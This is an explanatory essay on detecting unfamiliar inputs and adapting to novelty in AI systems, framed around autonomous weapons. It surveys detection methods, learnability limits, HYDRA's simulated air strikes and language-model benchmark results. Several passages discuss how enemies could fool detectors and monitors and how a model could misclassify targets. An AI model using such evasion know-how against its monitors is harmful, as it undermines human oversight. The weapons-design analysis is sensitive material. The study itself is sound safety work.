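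For images, engineers usually calculate the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, using the features that a network computes just before it chooses a class. They assume that unfamiliar objects have unfamiliar features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had learned nothing that separated cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than chance.

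Using too many features can also make detection worse. In larger networks, detection improved considerably when the researchers kept only the features that best separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. But the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others, so engineers who do not know what a weapon will encounter cannot know which features to keep.

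### Reconstruction, disagreement and calibration

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from the list. Engineers train it on familiar images and raise an alarm when the rebuilt image x̂ differs too much from the original x:

error = ‖x − x̂‖²

The formula adds up the squared differences between the pixels. It relies on the autoencoder rebuilding familiar images well and others badly, which does not always happen. Fog may be completely new to the system but still easy to rebuild, because the image is almost uniformly grey. In their review of the field, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) report that reconstruction error is less accurate for inputs at the edge of the familiar range, and that adding the Mahalanobis distance can help.

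Li and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained to model ordinary photographs of faces. The models that fitted the faces best were not consistently better at detecting photographs of other things. A model of familiar images estimates how probable an image would be if it were familiar. Deciding whether the image is new also requires knowing how probable it would be if it were new, and nobody has the data for that.

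Engineers can also train several networks on the same task and check whether they agree. This is an ensemble, and its disagreement is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one network gives a vehicle a 99 per cent chance of being a tank and another gives it a 99 per cent chance of being a truck, their average prediction is 50–50. That average has an entropy of 1 bit and the separate predictions have about 0.08 bits each, so the disagreement is about 0.92 bits. If both networks put the chances at 50–50, the disagreement is zero because their predictions are identical. An ensemble can therefore distinguish an ambiguous view of a familiar object from an object that its networks classify differently because their training didn't settle what it is.

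Ensembles fail when all their networks make the same mistake, which is likely if the networks learned from the same photographs. Li and colleagues used a related technique that estimates the uncertainty in the settings of a network's last layer. As they added familiar training data, this uncertainty shrank and detection got worse. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and similar approximations inadequate for most safety-critical systems in operation, but useful for testing them beforehand.

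Conformal prediction, which Dario and colleagues list among the methods for estimating uncertainty, adds a guarantee to a score from any of these methods. Engineers set aside n familiar examples, compute a strangeness score for each, and compare a new input with them:

p = (1 + number of set-aside scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

With 999 set-aside images, a new image that scores higher than all but nine of them has a p of 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. If the system raises an alarm whenever p is 5 per cent or less, familiar images will set it off at most 5 per cent of the time on average. This guarantee holds only if the new familiar images come from the same source as the ones set aside, so a system that uses summer photographs for comparison has no guaranteed false-alarm rate in winter. The formula also does not guarantee that the system will catch any particular share of unfamiliar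 images.

Detectors can also look for unfamiliar events. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) describes software that defends a computer network and learns in training how likely each of its actions is to lead to each result. If an action later leads to a result whose learned probability is below a set threshold, the software raises an alarm so that human experts can take over.

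Such a detector may need to combine evidence across missions, as the aircraft losses in Scenario Zero illustrate. If the threshold were 1 per cent and the agent expected to lose a jet on 5 per cent of missions, the detector would not raise an alarm at any single loss, however many came in a row.

### Counting alarms

A detector with low error rates can still produce alarms that are nearly all false when novel scenes are rare. Suppose a camera records 10,000 scenes, of which 10 are novel, and the detector flags 95 per cent of the novel scenes and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. It would raise about 500 false alarms and about 10 correct ones.

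| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 10 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary | 9,990 | 499.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 509 |

Only 9 or 10 of the 509 alarms are real, or fewer than one in 50. To make half of them real, engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one in every 1,000 ordinary scenes without missing any more novel ones. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common novel scenes are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 scenes were novel, the same monitor would give 2,300 alarms, of which 1,900 would be real.

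False alarms do the most harm when a person has to check them all, because an operator who has dismissed 50 in a row may well dismiss a real alarm. A weapon that held fire at every alarm would lose about one ordinary attack in 20, which some commanders might accept. The share of novel scenes that raise no alarm matters more to the people near the target, and it is often much higher than 5 per cent.

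### Near and far

Researchers test detectors by training a network on one collection of images, then showing it a mix of images from that collection and another. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that they can also leave one class of images out of training and use it as the unfamiliar one. They call unfamiliar images "near" if they resemble the training images and "far" if they are very different.

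The usual measure of a detector, AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 per cent, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

The table below compares two detectors on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. The softmax figures come from *AOE* (2026) and are averages over several sets of unfamiliar images. The CLIP figures come from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses CLIP, a large model trained on captioned pictures. In the CLIP rows, the near images come from the other CIFAR collection and the far images are handwritten digits.

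| Familiar images | Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP-based | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP-based | 84.2% | 100.0% |

The CLIP-based detector is nearly perfect at telling photographs from handwritten digits, but a weapon will seldom need to do that. It is more likely to meet a new model of truck among familiar ones, which is closer to the near test. Far images are also not always easier to detect than near ones, and in the softmax results for CIFAR-100 they were slightly harder.

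Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They tested 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images, using each detector with 56 versions of one network design. All the versions were trained on the same large photograph collection, but by different methods. Unfamiliar images that resembled the training photographs were the hardest to detect. No detector was best in every case, and the match between detector and training method mattered more than either did alone.

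More accurate networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images, up to the accuracy of the standard version, which classified 76 per cent of familiar images correctly. Networks more accurate than that were slightly worse at detection. An army that buys a more accurate recognition model may therefore get a weapon that is no better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The study also shows that softmax confidence partly detects the network's mistakes rather than unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 91 per cent when the network had classified the familiar images correctly, but only 68 per cent when it had misclassified them. Another detector, which uses statistics from several layers of the network, scored about 90 per cent in both cases.

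A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with detectors based on confidence and similar scores, using thresholds that let through 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images also got through. In the invented example of 10,000 scenes, such a detector would give as many false alarms as before but catch no more than four of the ten novel scenes.

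Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images to find the best any detector could do with a network's features. With the largest network they tested, which had learned from images across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult near test. Hodge and colleagues report that CLIP detected near images with over 90 per cent accuracy when researchers gave it the names of the unfamiliar classes, but this helps only with classes that somebody has already thought of.

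Engineers can also show a detector examples of unfamiliar things during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a detector for self-driving cars that learns from street photographs with objects pasted into them at random. The tests include animals, unusual vehicles and debris on the road.

It is difficult to choose training examples that resemble the unfamiliar inputs a system will meet. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that extra class, but it failed with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

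### Photographs from the air

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, ran a test closer to a drone's task. They trained networks to classify aerial photographs, then tested them on other collections, with photographs of different places and from different sources. They kept only classes that the collections shared, so every photograph still had a correct answer. On one of the new collections, the accuracy of their smallest network fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent, so it made almost nine times as many errors.

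Detectors that judged one photograph at a time did poorly. With the smallest network, six of them had AUROCs between 71 and 77 per cent. Almansour and Tonguz also report false-positive rates of 83 to 88 per cent at a true-positive rate of 95 per cent. These rates would be bad for a weapon under either of the two definitions researchers use. Under one, the detectors missed at least 83 in 100 new photographs when they accepted 95 in 100 familiar ones. Under the other, they raised false alarms on at least 83 in 100 familiar photographs when they caught 95 in 100 new ones.

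The detectors were at least fast, taking between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per photograph on a data-centre graphics processor.

Detectors did better when they compared groups of 16, 32 or 64 photographs with the training data, and one was consistently good even with groups of 16. Small differences that mean little in one photograph add up over many. But at 30 pictures a second, a camera needs about half a second to collect 16 pictures and two seconds to collect 64. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers roughly 15 metres in the shorter time and 60 in the longer. Successive pictures from a drone also show almost the same ground, so they contain less information than the same number of separate photographs. An alarm for the whole group indicates that the area looks different but doesn't identify which object in it the weapon should avoid.

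The smallest network was still right on more than five in six of the new photographs. A detector that raised an alarm for every new photograph would have correctly identified them as unfamiliar, but it would usually have been wrong if the alarm was meant to predict an error. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing.

Dario and colleagues therefore divide the work between three monitors. One checks whether the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, which are similar to a weapon's limits on area and time. Another detects unfamiliar images. The third looks for signs of error by comparing the network's internal values with their ranges when the network was right. The researchers judge the monitors by the share of dangerous images they block, the share they let through and the share of safe images they block. For a weapon,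 these measures are more informative than AUROC because they depend on whether the network would have made a mistake.

Training data can also differ from the specified conditions more than engineers expect. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the runway collection (64 per cent) fell within the landing conditions that Dario and colleagues had specified. They removed the rest before training. Without this check, the image monitor would have treated approaches outside those conditions as familiar.

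### What no detector can learn

Better engineering will probably improve these results, but mathematicians have shown that some limits will remain. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that an algorithm that sees only familiar examples cannot learn to detect every kind of novelty unless the situations under consideration are restricted. They count detection as learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error in every one of those situations as its training data grows.

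Software cannot always learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples, partly because the two can look alike. Suppose a blurred shape is equally likely to appear whether the object behind it is familiar or new. The best rule is to accept the shape as familiar if only one object in 100 is new, but to raise an alarm if 99 in 100 are. The training data contain no new objects, so engineers cannot use them to tell which rule is right, however many familiar examples they add.

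Fang and colleagues also proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with familiar ones, because a detector may be unable to locate the edge of the familiar region. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to performance measured by AUROC.

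These theorems rule out a method that works everywhere, but not a good detector for one kind of mission. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable for images when the new ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. The theorems also apply to any learner that has only familiar examples to learn from, so they don't show that people have an ability machines lack. A soldier may do better because he has seen more of the world, but he isn't guaranteed to recognise every unfamiliar situation either.

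Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give more positive results. If every new input lies more than some known distance from every familiar one, a detector can accept anything within that distance of a training example and raise an alarm for the rest. This detector never accepts a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow. They also show that detection can be learnable without such a gap when the familiar or the new inputs are spread smoothly enough. But they disprove a conjecture from the earlier work by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and new inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the detector may use as many examples as it needs.

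In experiments, software usually detects unfamiliar images more easily when they differ greatly from its training data than when they resemble it. But engineers have to assume that unfamiliar inputs will differ enough to be detected, because they cannot measure the difference for inputs they have not seen. In war, an enemy may also try to reduce that difference.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a proof about detectors that reduce each input to a single number. If different inputs can get the same number, some collections of new inputs will have scores that exactly match those of familiar ones. For instance, a detector that measures only average brightness cannot distinguish a field of tanks from an equally bright field of tractors. Using several measurements makes such matches rarer.

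The other result concerns detectors that adjust their own thresholds. A weapon flying into the evening, for example, might gradually reset its threshold so that the fading light does not cause constant alarms. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that a detector cannot always do this without losing some of its ability to detect novelty, unless it has labelled examples or makes further assumptions. The same stream of odd readings could come from familiar objects in new light or from new objects, so a detector that resets its threshold to accept the familiar objects will also accept the new ones.

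### Deception and changed meaning

Nearly all of these tests use images that were not chosen to fool the detector, but an enemy would try to fool it. A detector that catches 99 per cent of unfamiliar objects on average may do much worse against an opponent who looks for the objects it misses, because the opponent needs to find only one.

Dario and colleagues classify inputs subtly altered to mislead a network as errors within the familiar range, not as unfamiliar inputs. A monitor that examines only the image may therefore miss them, which is one reason they add another monitor that checks for signs of error inside the network. That monitor might catch some, but an enemy could try to fool it too. An enemy could also make ordinary scenes look strange, which would produce false alarms.

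A detector has even less to work with when nobody alters the object but its meaning changes. Hodge and colleagues distinguish several kinds of shift between training and use. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their correct labels do not, as when a camera that learned by day has to work at night. A label shift may bring in a new class. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct label changes:

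p(x) stays the same, p(y | x) changes

Here x is the input and y is its correct label. The borrowed bus is an example. After the army returns the bus, x is the same, but "military objective" is no longer the correct y.

A detector that examines only x will flag the returned bus exactly as often as it flagged the borrowed one. If its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, it will flag about 5 per cent of returned buses, and only by chance. Better features, more networks or a larger training set will not change this if the readings are the same.

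Engineers can help only by having the weapon measure other things that might change once the bus is back in civilian use, such as who boards it, where it stops or whether it travels with military vehicles. If the army returned the bus an hour ago and it is standing empty at the same depot, there may be no difference for any sensor on the drone to detect, and the drone would need a message from somebody who knew the bus had been returned.

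## Whether machines can adapt to complex novelty

Comparing images with training data cannot reveal that an army has returned a borrowed bus, but a system that acts can also compare the results of its actions with what it predicted. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that captures a piece and loses one of its own in the process. The board looked ordinary before the move, but the resulting position differs from the one the program predicted, which is evidence that a rule has changed. To keep playing well, the program would have to work out the new rule.

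### Finding the change that explains the result

Software can adapt to complex novelty if it has a model of how the world works that it can use to predict the results of its actions. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, a design for agents that use such a model. The agent makes a plan, predicts what each step will do, carries out the plan and measures how far the results differ from the prediction. If the difference is too large, it searches for a change that would have let the model predict what happened, then makes a new plan with the repaired model.

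HYDRA measures the difference with an inconsistency score:

C = Σᵢ γⁱ ‖oᵢ − eᵢ‖

Here oᵢ is the state the agent observed at step i, eᵢ is the state it expected, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, because small errors grow over time. If the predictions are off by 0, 1 and 2 metres at steps 0, 1 and 2, and γ is 0.9, the score is 0 + 0.9 + 1.62 = 2.52.

The search tries small changes to the model, such as slightly stronger gravity or a slightly heavier object. After each change it simulates the old plan again and recalculates the score. It favours repairs that lower the score with little change to the model, and it stops once the score falls below a threshold.

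The researchers tested this on a three-dimensional version of the cart-and-pole task. They ran ten trials of 30 attempts each and made the cart ten times heavier after the seventh attempt. HYDRA's performance fell from nearly perfect to about 40 per cent, then recovered almost completely in as few as six attempts. A neural network that had learned the task by trial and error fell to about 20 per cent and needed 300 attempts to return to 40 per cent. HYDRA was faster because it had to correct only one number. In one repair, it correctly changed the cart's mass from 1 to 10 and left everything else unchanged.

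HYDRA had mixed results when the rules of the simulated world changed. When the researchers roughly doubled gravity in the cart task, HYDRA coped without repairing its model. At about eight times normal gravity, it repeatedly tried to repair its model, but this could not help because the pole had become uncontrollable. In Angry Birds with stronger gravity, HYDRA recovered by the 28th attempt, about 20 attempts after the change, though some trials took much longer than others.

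HYDRA usually assumes that only one thing has changed, which makes the search manageable. In the heavy-cart test, this assumption cut the average repair time from 19 seconds to 1.34 seconds. But an enemy may well change several things at once, for instance by moving a launcher and giving it new missiles on the same night.

A more important limit is that HYDRA can alter only the quantities its designers marked as adjustable. In the cart task these included masses, forces, speeds and gravity. If a child grabbed the pole, HYDRA might find a mass or a force that roughly fitted the movement, but it would have no way to represent the child. This supports the critics' premise that a machine can choose only among the descriptions people gave it.

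HYDRA can also change the order of its tasks, which looks more like reframing. In one altered Angry Birds level, hitting the lower pig first makes a platform collapse, and the fallen blocks protect the other pig. HYDRA learned to shoot the pigs in the opposite order, but it did this by moving the task at the top of its list to the bottom, without working out why the first order had failed.

### Changed rules in games

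A Monopoly agent described in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) can work out that somebody has loaded the dice. The testers kept the changes secret from it. The agent starts with an estimate of how likely each number is and updates the estimate after every roll. For a six-sided die, a simple version of this calculation is

estimate = (times the number has come up + a) / (all rolls + 6a)

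where a sets how strongly the agent believes at the start that the die is fair. Suppose a is 10 and half of all rolls are sixes. After 60 rolls the agent puts the chance of a six at one third, and after 600 rolls at 47 per cent. A smaller a would make it learn faster, but an ordinary run of luck would also mislead it more often.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) handles the same trade-off by counting failures. Its agent stops learning when training ends and resumes learning if one of its rules fails a set number of times in a row. As with the repeated losses in Scenario Zero, a longer run of failures is stronger evidence of a change. Waiting for a longer run does little harm in a game, but each failure by a weapon might be an attack on the wrong vehicle.

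In the Angry Birds tests by Gamage and colleagues, some programs adapted better than people to one kind of change. When the researchers changed how objects affect one another, the best program eventually completed 75 per cent of levels and people completed 69 per cent. But the program had 40 attempts at the altered levels and people had four. People did better when the goals changed, by 78 per cent to 54 per cent.

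With gravity reversed, people completed 92 per cent of levels, while the most successful program, which fired birds at random, completed 3 per cent. The learning programs failed because they relied on a supplied component to calculate each bird's path, and reversing gravity made every calculation wrong. They could learn which shot to choose, but they had no means of correcting the component.

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which funded much of this research, took care to keep its tests honest. Holder and colleagues report that ten teams built agents and six other teams designed the tests, and that the builders did not know which changes their agents would face. The main measure was

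reaction = the agent's performance after the change / an ordinary agent's performance before it

If an ordinary agent wins 80 per cent of games before the change and the adaptive agent wins 60 per cent after it, the score is 0.75.

Two of the programme's findings cast some doubt on the idea that a system should detect a change, characterise it and then adapt to it. An agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on whether it had detected the change accurately. The methods teams developed to characterise changes also did little to help their agents adapt. Some agents were robust because their approach never relied on the detail that changed.

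### Simulated air strikes

In 2024, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues moved HYDRA from games to military simulation in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*. Chao had also worked on Scenario Zero, in which jets kept flying into range of an improved missile. In the new experiments, aircraft had to destroy a radar station without being hit by surface-to-air missiles. The researchers introduced a change at a random point in each 20-battle campaign. They compared HYDRA with an agent that could neither detect changes nor repair its model.

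These are HYDRA's results in the more realistic of two simulators.

| What changed | Campaigns with change detected | False alarms | Target destroyed before | Target destroyed after | Aircraft surviving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site near the target | 100% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Longer missile range | 100% | 22% | 78% | 9% | 64% |
| Tougher target | 100% | 17% | 83% | 64% | 93% |
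| Severe weather | 94% | 0% | 100% | 71% | 100% |

The comparison agent never destroyed the target after any of these changes. When the missiles gained range, it lost all its aircraft, and when there was a protected site near the target, it hit that site every time. HYDRA was clearly better after a change. Before the change, however, the comparison agent always destroyed the target, while HYDRA failed 22 per cent of the time in one set of campaigns and 17 per cent in another. HYDRA's false-alarm rates in those campaigns were the same, which suggests that the false alarms and the failures were connected. If so, the ability to adapt made HYDRA worse at ordinary missions.

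The low figure for the protected site is a success, because the researchers wanted the agent to abort. The figure for longer-range missiles is not a success, because HYDRA saved about two thirds of its aircraft but seldom completed the mission, so it had mostly learned to stay away. In the simpler simulator, HYDRA always destroyed the target when facing longer-range missiles, but only half of its aircraft survived.

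The researchers tested changed goals and new events only in the simpler simulator, where enemy aircraft patrolled a different area or an advanced fighter appeared. HYDRA detected every change, raised no false alarms, repaired its model after one battle and destroyed the target every time, but again only half of the aircraft survived.

However, the repair was often wrong. HYDRA inferred that the ground missiles had gained range, so it sent its aircraft on a wider route, which happened to avoid the fighters as well. The researchers had given it five kinds of change to consider: bad-weather zones, no-fly zones, protected sites near a target, missile ranges and the toughness of enemy units. The list did not include enemy fighters, so HYDRA chose the closest available explanation. This worked while the fighters stayed near the missiles. If the fighters had moved to the wider route, the same repair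 would have sent the aircraft towards them.

HYDRA adapted only between battles. It needed one battle to repair its model for most changes, and three to locate a storm that could have been anywhere along the route. The repairs took between 6.5 and 74 seconds on an ordinary six-core computer. In that time, a drone flying at 100 km/h would travel between about 180 metres and 2 kilometres. Chao and colleagues leave adaptation during a mission to future work.

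The agent found out that it had hit a protected site only from a simulated news report after the battle. It then worked out which target the site must be near. It learned the right lesson from a single mistake, but only because somebody reported the mistake truthfully and in a form it could use.

### Language models

HYDRA misread the fighters because nobody had listed fighters as a possible explanation. Liu and colleagues argue that any agent needs rich knowledge of the world before it can characterise something new. Large language models could supply that knowledge because they learn from enormous amounts of text about fighters, hospitals, childbirth and most other subjects.

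The slowness of language models was an early obstacle. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues paired a language model with a faster component that compares what a robot observes with stored examples of ordinary situations. If the faster component flags an anomaly, the language model assesses whether it matters and chooses a fallback plan. While the model runs, the robot moves only in ways that keep all the fallback plans possible. For example, a delivery drone would not fly past its last safe landing place until the model had finished.

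People still had to write the fallback plans in advance. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues reduced the need for this in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025). In their design, models that handle both images and text identify possible dangers and safe destinations during normal operation, so that faster software can plan a route as soon as an alarm comes.

Language models can also repair the kind of model that HYDRA uses, and they can change more than its numbers. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to repair faulty descriptions in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, by "rethinking the planning abstraction". The language model may revise the types of object, the properties they can have, the possible actions and the goal. For the car at the checkpoint, it could add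 the property "carrying a patient" to a description that had included only position and speed.

Rethinking a problem is very close to what critics say a machine cannot do, but instructing a model to do it does not show that the model does it well. Its designers apparently saw the danger of too much freedom, because they also tell the model to keep hard constraints exactly as they are and not to change the task silently if the description contradicts itself. A weapon would need these restrictions even more, since a system that can reclassify a bus as a civilian vehicle can also reclassify an ambulance as a troop carrier.

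### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of whether general models can handle unfamiliar situations. A model is placed in simple game-like worlds without instructions and has to discover the rules and the aim by acting. Its score depends on how efficiently it learns. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reports that when the test came out in 2026, people solved these worlds reliably, while the leading models all scored below 1 per cent.

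The gap closed within the year. In July Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 30.2 per cent, beating the previous record of 7.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* show November scores of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The Decoder article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that, while earning its score, Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, which researchers had not seen a model do before. This is a fairly clear case of reframing, because nobody had told the model that the games involved algebra.

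The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two runs with different software. In one, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7 per cent at a cost of $26,000. In the other, the software preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests, and the model scored 99.9 per cent at a cost of $19,000, although it was set to reason less. An agent learns a new situation partly by remembering what it has already tried, so a weapon that judged each camera image separately would lose much of its ability to learn, even with an excellent model.

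ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games, like real-world tasks, require a player to handle novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt. The comparison is reasonable for the reasoning involved, but the games deliberately leave out most of what makes a battlefield hard to interpret, such as smoke, broken sensors and people who may be lying. A player can also explore without hurting anyone, because a wrong move only lowers the score.

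### Proofs can be checked

Mathematics provides even stronger evidence against the claim that machines only recombine what people gave them. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard tasks. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

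A critic could reply that the models still built these proofs from concepts they had learned, but so do mathematicians.

Success in mathematics does not carry over directly to weapons, because a computer can check every step of a proof. Suppose a model finds a correct argument only once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts and a checker rejects the bad ones, the chance that at least one is correct is

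1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A weapon that chose correctly once in 1,000 attempts would be useless, because it could not undo the other 999 choices. The best models are far more reliable than that on many tasks, but readers cannot tell from a published proof how many attempts failed first.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. ARC-AGI-3 is on the verifiable side along with mathematics, because the game shows whether a player has finished a level. Choosing a target is partly verifiable, since people can label photographs of tanks and check a model's answers against the labels. Judging whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians is much more open-ended, and informed people often disagree about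 it even after the attack.

### From a test to a weapon

The models that learn unfamiliar games almost perfectly run in data centres. ARC Prize lists several smaller or cheaper models from autumn 2026 that did far worse: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81 per cent, Claude Haiku 5.5 2.82 and Inkling 2 Small 2.55. Even these are probably too large for a small computer like the one in the Molniya. A drone with a radio link could consult a larger model elsewhere, but an enemy can jam the link. This obstacle may not last long, because the smaller models already score better than the best model did when the test came out.

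An attack drone also gets only one attempt, because it destroys itself when it attacks, whereas HYDRA needed at least one lost or failed battle to learn from. An army could collect results from earlier flights and use them to update later drones, but a drone that sends nothing back adds very little to those results.

An opponent can exploit a weapon's ability to adapt. Chao's agent avoided a whole area after one loss, so an enemy who understood it could fire a few long-range missiles early in a campaign and keep the agent's aircraft away for weeks. This risk did not arise with the simulated weather or the cart, because no opponent controlled them. A weapon that never adapts cannot be manipulated this way, but an enemy can exploit its fixed behaviour instead.

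Lack of feedback is the hardest problem to solve with a better model. A drone gets plenty of reliable feedback about flying. If the wind pushes it off course, its sensors show the error within a second, and it can correct its model many times before it arrives. But it gets almost no feedback about whether a target was lawful. Suppose it attacks the bus that the army has returned. A second drone's camera might show that the bus is on fire, but not who was using it. A system that learned from destroyed targets would count this attack as a success and become more likely to attack the next bus.

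In the simulation, a truthful news report corrected this kind of error. In a real war, such reports may come weeks later, and both sides have reasons to falsify them. The adaptation researchers have demonstrated is therefore much better evidence that a weapon could learn to evade a new missile than that it could learn whom to spare.

Adaptation also weakens the evidence from testing. Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume safety guarantees still hold outside the conditions a system was designed for. A weapon that repairs its model in flight has left those conditions, and its model is no longer quite the one the testers approved. Engineers could allow repairs to the parts that control flight but not to those that identify targets. This would keep most of the benefit, though the weapon would still not recognise a new kind of civilian vehicle.

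### What a developer and the Pentagon have said

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for them, though Amodei said the company had offered to help make such systems more reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same week that the military did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but he insisted the military should be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

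Neither side argued in public that the models were ready. They disagreed about whether a company that sells a model may decide what an army does with it. Amodei was also judging the models of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model that month, scored 0.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and nine months later its successor scored 97.72 per cent. The claim that these models cannot cope with unfamiliar rules is therefore out of date. But no comparable published test measures how often they would correctly hold fire on a returned bus with only a camera and ten seconds to decide.

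## What a weapon should do when a situation is unfamiliar

A weapon that detects something unfamiliar can abstain, which means it holds fire because its assessment of the situation may be unreliable. This is usually the right response for a drone over a city. But if a gun that defends a ship against missiles abstains, the crew may die, so people have to decide before deployment what each weapon should do when it detects something unfamiliar.

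### Four responses to an alarm

Suppose a drone is searching a road for tanks when its monitor raises an alarm about a vehicle ahead. The drone could hold fire on that vehicle and keep searching, abort the mission, ask an operator, or continue with the attack.

A drone loses little by holding fire if it can circle and look again. What looked like a tank may turn out to be a combine harvester when seen from the other side. But holding fire on one vehicle is not enough when the whole area is unfamiliar. If fog has made the recognition model unreliable, the next vehicle will be just as hard to judge, and the drone may attack it without signalling a problem. In that case, the drone should abort its mission.

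Aborting an attack is difficult for a weapon full of explosives. A drone without enough battery to fly home has to come down somewhere, and a child may find it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025, recommends that a weapon be able to destroy or disarm itself if people cannot supervise it and switch it off. Over a town, disarming is safer than self-destruction, because an explosion above a street could kill the same people as a mistaken attack. States applied a similar idea to sea mines in 1907, when they agreed to ban unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them.

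A weapon can ask an operator only over a radio link, which the Molniya apparently did not have and which an enemy can jam. Designers therefore have to choose what the weapon does when it gets no answer. If it attacks anyway, an enemy who jams the link removes the safeguard of asking an operator. Holding fire lets the enemy protect its tanks by jamming, but that outcome is much easier to accept when the weapon is over a city.

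The operator also needs enough time to understand the scene. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 9 km away, flying at 300 metres per second, and the gun must open fire before the missile is within 3 km. The crew has 20 seconds, which may be enough for someone already watching the screen, but probably not for someone who first has to find out what the alarm is about. A drone with ten minutes of battery left, however, can circle while a person looks at its pictures.

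Even with plenty of time, an operator can help only if they know something the weapon does not. If a drone sent its picture of the returned bus to an operator who had not heard about the return, the operator would think the army was still using it.

It makes sense for a weapon to continue when the unfamiliar detail hardly affects whether the target is correct, or when delay is very dangerous. An object approaching a warship at three times the speed of sound is almost certainly a missile, even if its radar signature is new. But urgency can mislead people. The crew of the Vincennes thought they had to act quickly, and they shot down an airliner.

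### When to attack and when to abstain

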